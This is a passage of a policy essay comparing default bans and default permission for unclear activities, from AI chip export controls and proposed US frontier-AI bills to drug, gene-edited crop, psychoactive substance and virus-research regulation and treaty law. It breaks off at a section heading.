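The strictest default ban in current AI policy applies to chips. American companies can export most goods without a licence, but not those on the Commerce Department's control list, which has included advanced AI chips since October 2022. For chips going to China, the department adopted a presumption of denial, under which it refuses a licence unless the exporter gives a convincing reason to grant one. The presumption depends on the buyer's country much more than on what the buyer plans to do, so a Chinese hospital that wanted the chips to read scans would have faced the same presumption as a Chinese company building a rival to ChatGPT.

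Borderline chips have caused repeated trouble. The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia made versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and legally sold them in China for about a year. In October 2023 the department removed the connection-speed test and instead restricted chips based on their processing power, both in total and relative to chip area. It also created a category for somewhat weaker chips. Exporters had to notify the department before selling these to China, and officials had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence.

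Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence for this chip too. The government can therefore close a gap within days, without waiting for a new general rule. But in July it reversed course, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. A rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200, which has several times the H20's processing power. These reversals had more to do with trade and industrial policy than with new evidence about danger. If a default ban rests only on a government's own policy, the government can drop it as quickly as it adopted it.

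### The bills before Congress

No U.S. federal law requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. Some members of Congress want stricter rules. Besides the Sanders-Casar bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 requiring the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

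The main US federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, would keep AI activities allowed by default. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo yearly audits by licensed outside verifiers. According to Obernolte's office, the bill covers only developers that invest heavily in AI research, so a university team would probably fall outside it. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, reports that the risk would have to be imminent and catastrophic, and that the bill defines "catastrophic" as death or serious injury for more than 50 people or more than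 $1 billion in property damage.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, has similar damage thresholds but makes a model harder to block. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not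 tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft permit unclear activities by default. Suppose evaluators find that a new model guides a novice through half the steps of making a biological weapon, but cannot tell whether it would help with the rest. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model first, and the company would ordinarily have to go to court to reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while the department prepared its case. This difference could matter a great deal in an emergency. But officials would struggle to call this danger imminent under either text, so the model would probably stay on the market. A 1 per cent chance of killing thousands of people might easily justify a ban under the B/(B + L) rule, but hardly anyone would call it imminent.

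One argument for involving a court is that an official who can shut down any model at once can also use that power against a political opponent. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. A court that had to decide within days would offer some protection against such abuse without leaving a dangerous model in use for months. Hashim also says the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

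The evaluators might be a bigger weakness than the court. Under Anthropic's draft, they would not need a licence, and the companies they check could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, a review that missed more than about 28 per cent of the dangerous ones was worse than a total ban, and a lax auditor could easily miss that many.

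Both bills would also override many state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Under that draft, only Congress could adopt a stricter default. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

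### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, but they did not agree to stop superintelligence.

Neither step requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own safety rules, but the company still decides how to handle unclear activities. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that breaks them would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government.

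### When an unclear activity is also speech

Even if a legislature passed a default ban, courts could strike it down. In the United States, the main obstacle is the constitutional protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how that protection would affect government approval for models and secrecy for dangerous research. Aaron Scher also worked on the draft agreement, so the paper comes from people who want such policies to survive.

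In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed that the program's source code was speech because researchers used it to communicate ideas. An appeals court distinguished source code from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never decided whether code is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody can read as an expression of ideas. If they are right, the university team's method would have more protection than the weights of a dangerous model.

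A government order not to publish research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing documents about the Vietnam War, even though the documents were classified. According to Mark and Scher, the case means the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Nobody can show this for an unclear method, because a method proven to cause such damage would no longer be unclear. Even the born-secret rule for nuclear research has rarely been tested in court, and the government could defend that rule by pointing to bombs that had actually exploded. The research bans in Article VIII of the draft agreement would therefore be very vulnerable to challenge in an American court.

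Licensing the release of models has better prospects in court. Courts accept licensing systems that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions come quickly, applicants can appeal to a court, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The last condition conflicts with a pure default ban. A law could still make developers run tests and hand over the results, but if the evidence remained inconclusive, the agency might have to grant the licence.

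Mark and Scher see a way around this. If a law regulates what a model does rather than which ideas it expresses, courts may treat it as content-neutral. The safeguards would then be unnecessary, and the government would only need to show that the law is substantially related to an important interest. But language models act mostly by producing text, so a judge could see a safety test as censorship. The law would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher suggest using the risk categories in the companies' own safety policies as a template for narrow rules. They also rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. That reasoning could cover AI help with biological weapons fairly well, but it may not persuade a judge who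 thinks loss of control over AI is science fiction.

### Who may decide, and how fast

American courts also limit what an agency can do without clear instructions from Congress. Since a 2022 ruling on power plants, agencies have needed explicit authority to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024, judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. So a president could not easily create a default ban by order. President Biden's executive order on AI relied on a 1950 law about defence supplies, which Mark and Scher consider too weak a basis for restricting models.

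Even with authority from Congress, an agency could be too slow. Before a major rule takes effect, the White House budget office can review the proposal for up to 90 days, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer every comment. If training methods improve threefold a year, a given amount of computing can do about twice as much by the end of that period, so a limit could be out of date on the day it takes effect.

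Congress could exempt the agency from the White House review and the comment period, as Mark and Scher recommend. Existing law also allows shortcuts for military and foreign affairs and for urgent cases. In 2003, aviation authorities used the shortcut for urgent cases to revoke pilots' licences on security grounds without a comment period, and a court upheld it. Courts could still review rules made quickly, and can strike down an agency's criteria as "arbitrary and capricious" if they are not based on evidence or are applied inconsistently. Under a default ban, the agency would have to explain why the evidence in a particular application was not good enough.

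Criminal penalties need especially clear wording. Under American constitutional law, a criminal statute is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. A statute that imposed prison for research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence might fail that test. A list of permitted techniques would be clearer, because a developer can check whether a technique is on it. Courts accept vaguer language in business regulation, particularly when penalties are civil and a company can ask the agency what a rule means. A legislature could therefore reserve prison for clear violations, such as training above a numerical limit without a licence, and let an agency rule on doubtful research.

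In Europe, a ban has to restrict fundamental rights proportionately. The European Union justified limiting free expression and the freedom to run a business even for its new ban on intimate images. It stressed that the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented, and that other systems need only reasonable safeguards. A default ban on unclear research would be much harder to defend in this way, because lawmakers could not specify the harm so precisely.

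| Regime | Default for an unclear activity | Who bears the burden of proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of banned practices | Permission | The authority | National authorities, then the courts |
| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Sale only after an assessment | The provider | Usually the provider, but an independent body for many regulated products |
| EU rules for large general-purpose models | Permission, with duties | The Commission, if it wants to restrict a model | The Commission, then the courts |
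| Chinese public generative AI services | Ban until the regulator accepts the filing | The provider | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| US exports of controlled AI chips to China | Ban without a licence | The exporter, most heavily under a presumption of denial | The Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Permission | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Permission | The Commerce Department | A federal court |
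| White House Accord (voluntary) | Permission | Nobody | The company |

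## What default bans have cost and prevented in other fields

Most default bans on AI are proposals or only a few years old, so there is little evidence of their effects. Regulators of medicines, crops, recreational drugs and virus research have more experience with such bans, and in some of these fields researchers have tried to work out what losses a ban caused and what it prevented.

### American medicines after 1962

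Before 1962 the United States allowed new medicines by default. A manufacturer sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe, and could sell it unless the agency objected within a fixed period of at most 180 days. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed that time limit and kept each new drug off the market until the FDA approved it. They also required the manufacturer to prove that the drug worked.

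Congress tightened drug rules in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the older law, as Peltzman (1973) points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, though people often cite thalidomide as proof that the 1962 rules were necessary. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe that even those rules would not have stopped it. The FDA was still reviewing the drug when reports of deformed babies arrived. The delay protected American families because other countries had already allowed thalidomide and discovered the harm.

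Sam Peltzman, an economist, wanted to know how many drugs the amendments had kept from patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years from 1948 to 1962:

n = a + bX + cP − kN.

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X and P measure how many prescriptions pharmacies had recently filled and how much people had spent on doctors (both as logarithms), and N is the number of drugs introduced since 1945. Peltzman assumed that a growing market attracts new drugs, while existing drugs leave less room for them. The equation explained 80 per cent of the variation before 1962. For the following years it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25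 to the amendments.

Losing 25 new drugs a year would have done no harm if they were all useless, so Peltzman checked how the American Medical Association's experts had rated the new drugs. Of 80 drugs from the last years before the amendments, 16 were unproven or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 afterwards. By this measure, the money that patients wasted on each year's new drugs fell from $17.3 million to $3.4 million. Peltzman estimated that the missing drugs would have been worth much more than this saving, and concluded that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all their drug purchases.

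This estimate has serious gaps. The article leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman treated in a separate study. The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, so the estimate depends on a recovery that the equation predicted from only 15 years of data.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman's method treats everything its equation doesn't explain as an effect of the amendments. Chemists may already have made the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more careful regardless of the law, and better safety science would have made testing more expensive anyway.

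They used Britain for comparison because it did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened without the amendments, then the amendments cut the number of new drugs per dollar by about half. A more careful calculation suggests that they made each new drug 2.3 times as expensive to develop. This is probably a low estimate, since British companies that wanted to sell in America also had to satisfy the FDA. However, the British figures include only two years before 1962. The amendments were therefore a major cause of the American decline, but probably not the only one.

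Much less is known about the benefits. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, call Peltzman's study the only significant attempt to weigh the amendments' benefits against their costs and think it may understate the benefits.

### One standard of proof for every disease

A default ban also needs a standard of proof. By convention, a drug trial may give a useless drug at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit would do patients the least harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, which would make the usual standard far too strict. For prostate cancer, a milder disease, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which would make the usual standard somewhat too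 lax.

An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), explains the method. Like the B/(B + L) rule, it weighs the harm from each kind of mistake, but it measures that harm in lost health, from 0 for none to 1 for death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of a useless drug score 0.07. Withholding a working drug from a patient with pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, withholding a working drug is slightly less bad than approving a useless one. The method sets the size of the trial and the limit together, because a longer trial gives better evidence but makes all the other patients wait.

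The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs in such trials work. If only one in ten did, the same formulas would put the best limit for pancreatic cancer at about 4 per cent, not far from the usual standard. The model also assumes that every drug has the same side effects, and it does not account for the possibility that companies would test more useless drugs if approval were easier.

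A regulator could use what it already knows about a drug instead of assuming even odds. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) broadly supports the FDA's draft guidance on trials that formally include such information. An AI regulator would find this harder because it has no long record of similar projects that turned out to be dangerous or harmless.

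### How Congress and the FDA loosened the rules

Trials cost about as much for a rare disease as for a common one, so the 1962 rules particularly discouraged drugs for rare diseases. Congress responded in 1983 with the Orphan Drug Act, which gave companies tax credits and seven years without competition from similar drugs. Between 1979 and 1998, the number of drugs for rare diseases grew more than fivefold, while the number of other drugs less than doubled. Danzon and Keuffel warn that some of the increase came from drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

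In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Between 1993 and 2003 the median review time for important new drugs fell from 14.9 to 6.7 months. The economist Mary Olson estimated that faster approval led to between 61 and 83 per cent more reports of fatal side effects. But patients also got good drugs sooner, and the additional harm offset only about 8 per cent of the years of life gained, or 11 per cent if doctors failed to report many cases. By this estimate, the slower reviews had deprived patients of far more years of life than they saved.

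The FDA can also move quickly in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

### Gene-edited crops in the European Union

A 2001 European directive requires anyone who wants to grow or sell a genetically modified plant to get authorisation. It exempts older ways of causing mutations, such as treating seeds with radiation or chemicals, because breeders had used them for decades. Gene editing came later. CRISPR, the best-known technique, lets a breeder change a chosen spot in a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species.

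In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. Breeders now needed authorisation to edit a single gene, but not to mutate many genes at random with radiation. The court created a default ban by interpreting an exemption. Like the permitted list in the draft agreement, the ban depended on the technique, even when ordinary breeding could have produced the same plant.

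The ruling's effect on plant breeding is hard to measure. Laboratories could continue their research, and companies rarely publish plans for crops they have abandoned. Much of the evidence comes from surveys in which seed companies report cancelling projects or moving them abroad, and these companies wanted the law changed. Comparing the years before and after the 2018 ruling is also difficult, because breeders were already unsure whether the directive applied to them. Comparing Europe with America doesn't isolate the ruling's effect either, because many European shoppers and governments had opposed genetically modified food long before it.

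The European Union has now partly reversed the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted new rules on 21 April 2026 (ERA Portal Austria, *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems*, 2026), and Parliament approved them on 17 June (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). A two-year implementation period follows publication (OFI Magazine, *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation*), so the rules will apply from mid-2028 at the earliest, about ten years after the ruling.

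Under the new EU rules described in ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026), plants with changes that conventional breeding could also achieve will count as roughly equivalent to ordinary crops once a national authority confirms that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes will still need authorisation under the old rules. Regulation will depend on the plant's final genetics and no longer on how the breeder made it, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026).

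A rule about results would be attractive for AI because new techniques would not make it outdated. But nobody can check a model's weights the way a laboratory can compare a plant's DNA with that of other plants.

### New drugs in Britain and New Zealand

Until 2016, whenever the British government banned a recreational drug, chemists could alter the molecule slightly and shops could sell the result as a "legal high". The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was meant to stop this. It forbids making or supplying any substance that affects people's minds by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, as well as health care and research. The ban applies even if a seller can prove that a new drug is harmless.

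The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) could only compare the situation before and after the Act, because the Act took effect throughout the United Kingdom at once. It found that open sales had virtually ended. Police forces counted 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, only three still operated from Britain in August 2017, although 17 had moved to other EU countries.

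The share of adults under 60 in England and Wales who had taken one of these drugs in the past year also fell, from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent (from about 244,000 people to 143,000). Overall drug use did not fall, so the Home Office thinks the Act probably caused most of this drop. Almost all of the drop was among people who also took other illegal drugs, which suggests that higher prices and closed shops mattered more than respect for the law.

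The results were much worse for the people most at risk. Homeless users often switched from shops to street dealers, and use in prisons continued or increased. Test purchases in Manchester found synthetic cannabinoids up to 700 times stronger than those the shops had sold. Social workers and drug services reported that some people had returned to heroin, cocaine or cannabis, but nobody could say how many. Deaths linked to the new drugs fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland.

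New substances also kept appearing. Government laboratories identified eight in the year after the Act took effect, the same number as the year before. The Home Office suggests that chemists may still have been trying to avoid other countries' laws or Britain's older drug law, which has heavier penalties. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a group that campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, calls the outcome an "extensive failure". The Home Office concludes that the Act achieved most of its main aims. Both assessments are defensible, since the Act closed the shops but did little for the heaviest users.

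Other changes make the Act's effect uncertain. The police and local councils had begun closing shops before the Act came into force, and in December 2016 the government moved an important group of synthetic cannabinoids under the older law. The number of newly reported substances also fell across Europe, from 98 in 2015 to 51 in 2017, partly because China had tightened its controls.

The exemptions worked well. The Home Office knew of no exempt trade or research that the Act had harmed, and had not needed to change the list of exemptions. Breweries and drug companies would have complained loudly about a problem, but a chemist with an idea for a safer substitute for alcohol had no existing business to lose and would not appear in the review's figures.

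New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 bans new drugs by default, but makers can apply to the health authorities to have a product approved as low-risk. At first, some existing products could stay on sale under interim approvals. The New Zealand Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation* explains that officials feared outlawing the whole market overnight would leave no industry to regulate. In January 2014 the regulator withdrew approval from several products that posed more than a low risk, as the New Zealand Gazette's *Revocation of Approvals of Psychoactive Products* (2014) records.

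In May 2014 Parliament cancelled the remaining interim approvals. It also barred applicants from supporting their case with animal tests, which made it much harder to show that a drug was low-risk. The health minister, quoted by Scoop, did not consider such tests justifiable for recreational drugs. The New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high act failing to meet objectives* reports that the health ministry's later review found that the ministry had approved no products and received no licence applications. Convictions under the Act rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017.

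The British ban without an approval procedure and the New Zealand ban with one had much the same result. The draft agreement's permitted list could have a similar effect on new training methods.

### Pauses in virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Its supporters hope to recognise dangerous strains early and develop vaccines, while its critics fear that a modified virus could escape and cause a pandemic.

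In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. This stopped about twenty projects, including some unlike the work that had caused the alarm. For example, ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers adapted the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines. The pause covered this work because it made the virus more dangerous to a mammal. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The first exemptions came within months, and roughly half of the projects eventually received one.

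The pause ended in December 2017, when a review panel took over. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Those approvals might mean that the work was safe, but they provide little evidence about the experiments the panel never saw, because the agencies that paid for the research decided which ones to send.

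In May 2025 President Trump ordered a second, wider pause. Axios reported that it would last until the government had "a safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told scientists to check their own projects for dangerous experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that no other federal agency had issued instructions in the first days, and suggested that Congress might examine how institutions should interpret the order.

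NIH's leadership and staff disagreed about which projects to pause. The leadership had asked one of its institutes for every project that could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Staff there removed the ones they judged not dangerous, and NIH's deputy director ordered them to submit the full list, according to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The staff had allowed doubtful projects by default, while the leadership wanted to ban them by default. Scientists whose work might have been harmless had to wait for a policy that did not exist yet.

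That policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and independent assessments of other risky projects. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. It therefore covers viruses that are not on a list, but researchers have to predict what an experiment might lead to. Defining an AI ban by its outcome presents the same difficulty.

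No one can say whether either pause prevented an outbreak. Both applied only to federally funded research, so laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue the same work.

### Losses that nobody notices

If a regulator approves a harmful drug, doctors can often identify the patients it hurt, and journalists can interview them. If the regulator discourages a company from developing a good drug, the patients it would have saved don't know what they lost. Nobody could have named the 25 drugs a year that Peltzman thought were missing. Officials therefore have good reason to fear wrongly allowing something more than wrongly banning something, even when the ban kills more people.

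People notice forgone benefits mainly when they already know what they are waiting for. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters because they knew of experimental drugs they could not get. If a university team decides not to invent a scan reader, no patients will protest, because they will not know about it. A change in the rules can also reveal a loss afterwards, as the growth in drugs for rare diseases did after 1983.

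The benefits of a ban are just as invisible when it guards against rare catastrophes. If no pandemic happens, people can't tell whether a funding pause prevented one or the paused experiment was harmless. But the suspended grants are easy to count, and the affected scientists can complain. After several years without a disaster, people might therefore loosen a ban that was working. Companies, investors and patients could likewise push to loosen a ban on advanced AI, even if it were preventing a disaster.

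### Who can correct a mistaken ban

| Ban | Harm it probably prevented | Who could correct it | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|
| American medicines | Sales of ineffective and some unsafe drugs | Congress and the FDA | 21 years to the Orphan Drug Act, 30 to faster reviews |
| European gene-edited crops | None that is easy to identify | The Council and Parliament | About 10 years, for the simpler changes |
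| British psychoactive substances | Open sales and some use | Parliament | No change to the exemptions by 2018 |
| New Zealand psychoactive substances | Open sales | Parliament and the health authorities | No product approved by the time of the review |
| American virus research, 2014 | Unknown | Heads of funding agencies | Months for the first exemptions, three years for the rest |
| American virus research, 2025 | Unknown | The White House and funding agencies | Almost 15 months to a new policy |

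Corrections were quickest where one official could exempt a single project, and took ten years or more where the mistake was in the law itself. By comparison, New Zealand's regulator withdrew its first mistaken approvals within about six months, because the products were on sale and people were taking them.

An exemption procedure helps only if somebody uses it. The virus researchers already had grants, laboratories and half-finished experiments, so they had good reason to seek exemptions. In New Zealand, nobody applied for a licence. A regulator could depend less on applicants to prompt corrections by re-examining its bans on fixed dates, and by paying for the tests itself when no company expects to profit from them.

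Someone also had the authority to end each of these bans. Even in the European Union, the Council could adopt the new rules on crops by a qualified majority, so no single government could block them. Under the draft agreement, either the United States or China could keep a mistaken ban in place.

### How far these cases resemble AI

Medicines are a good comparison for an AI that reads scans, but not for a general-purpose model that might escape control, because testing such a model could itself be dangerous. The success of faster drug reviews does not apply to such a model either, because society could weigh the additional deaths from side effects against longer lives, and doctors could withdraw a bad drug.

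Thalidomide also differs from superintelligence because American regulators could wait for evidence from Europe, where the drug harmed children. Under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, no country would be building one for others to learn from, and without a ban, the harm might spread beyond the country that built it.

Laws on gene-edited crops, like laws on AI training methods, may name a technique that soon goes out of date. The crops can also spread by themselves, which is why Taleb and colleagues counted genetically modified plants among the risks of ruin. But plants spread over growing seasons, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights within hours.

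Psychoactive drugs are a similar case to AI because their producers adapted faster than lawmakers did. The British experience suggests that a broad ban can remove large, visible suppliers but miss small, hidden ones. That weakness matters less for AI as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips in one place. Once better methods let developers manage with a few chips, inspectors would have much the same difficulty finding them as police have finding street dealers.

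Virus research is the closest comparison to AI. In both fields, the worst outcome could be global and irreversible, and some researchers may have to create a danger in order to study it. Both have also had similar disputes over definitions. But a pandemic would probably kill a fraction of humanity, while supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that everyone could die. The funding pauses worked by stopping government money for the experiments, an option an AI regulator lacks because companies pay for most advanced AI research themselves.

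AI also changes much faster than any of these fields. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after the ten years that Europe took to correct its rule on gene editing. In the 15 months between the American order on virus research and the new policy, they would become almost four times as efficient. A mistaken ban could therefore remain in force after the technique it covers is obsolete, and an activity allowed by mistake could become dangerous before the regulator finishes its review.

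A country's default can affect people abroad even without a treaty. In 1999 Wyeth withdrew its rotavirus vaccine from the American market because it occasionally caused a serious bowel disorder. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea but kills few American children, so the withdrawal was reasonable there. But the vaccine also became unavailable in poorer countries, where many more children die of the infection. Danzon and Keuffel report that these countries expressed no interest in using it, though for them the benefits might well have outweighed the risk.

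## How earlier treaties handled unclear cases

International law needs a default for when states disagree about an unclear activity. Lawyers usually trace this default to an accident in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could go ahead unless a rule forbade it.

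In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey, with its president casting the deciding vote after the judges split evenly. In the judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the court reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, through treaties or accepted custom, so restrictions on their independence cannot be presumed. Under this default permission, the United States may allow a training run if no rule forbids it, however uncertain the danger.

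The same judgment also contains a default ban. A state may not use its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, so Chinese inspectors could not enter an American data centre without American consent. If an AI agreement doesn't mention training or inspection, states may train models but may not inspect each other's data centres. Drafters therefore have to include both a restriction on training and a permission to inspect.

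The *Lotus* rule came up again when the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states objected to the word "permitted" because they thought they were free to use any weapon that no rule prohibited. They also cited a 1986 ruling that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. The International Court of Justice (1996) set aside the burden of proof, since the nuclear states before it did not dispute that the laws of war bound them. It found that using nuclear weapons would generally break those laws, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. The nuclear states kept their weapons and their plans, so in practice leaving the question open had the same effect as permission.

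### Reading a doubtful clause

Under an old maxim, *in dubio mitius*, judges should read a doubtful obligation in the way that burdens the state least. The maxim would allow most unclear research if applied to the draft agreement's ban on research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence. *Restrictive Interpretation of Investment Treaties* calls the maxim's legal status "at best controversial", although some tribunals have used it in disputes between investors and states.

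The International Court of Justice (2009) rejected a similar argument in a case about tourist boats on the San Juan River. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the river and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued for a narrow reading because the right limited its sovereignty. It translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would cover cargo but not passengers. The Court agreed that limits on sovereignty should not be presumed, but said that judges must interpret a limit in a treaty like any other clause, according to its text and what the parties intended. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) says the Court gave "short shrift" to the old presumption. The Court decided that the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce" and covered boats carrying paying tourists. It also rejected Costa Rica's broadest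 reading, under which almost any boat would have qualified.

The Court added that it did not matter whether "commerce" had meant only goods in 1858, because states that use a general term in a treaty with no end date normally expect its meaning to change. By that reasoning, "AI chip" in an agreement with no end date could cover hardware invented after states signed, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would stay the same until somebody changed it.

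This matters only if a dispute reaches a judge. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general, so each would usually apply its own reading of the treaty. That is a practical reason to write a default ban clearly enough that the other side can recognise a breach without a court.

### Does existing law already require states to act?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that now applies beyond the environment. They support this with rulings of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which found in 2011 that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the evidence is incomplete. They also argue that the right to life binds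 every state and requires governments to prevent foreseeable deaths, including deaths that private companies might cause.

The argument supports a duty to act better than it supports a default ban. Druzin and colleagues admit that reversing the burden of proof "has not yet received sufficient international support". In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute about pulp mills, that a precautionary approach could help interpret a treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. The clearest support they cite for reversing it is the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, a non-binding General Assembly resolution under which activities should not proceed while their possible harms are not fully understood.

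Even the weaker duty is uncertain. In 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and some scholars apply it only to the environment. Human rights law also binds states, not companies, so a laboratory would not break any international rule by training a dangerous model. If the duty does exist, a government could argue that audits and incident reports fulfil it. The university team could not tell from the argument whether it may test its method for reading chest scans.

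Precaution may be more useful to a government defending AI restrictions against a trade complaint. Druzin and colleagues point out that WTO judges have let states rely on respected minority opinions in science. But the European Community lost the best-known of these cases, about its import ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. A government that banned unclear AI products from abroad would still need some evidence.

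### A permitted list for the sea

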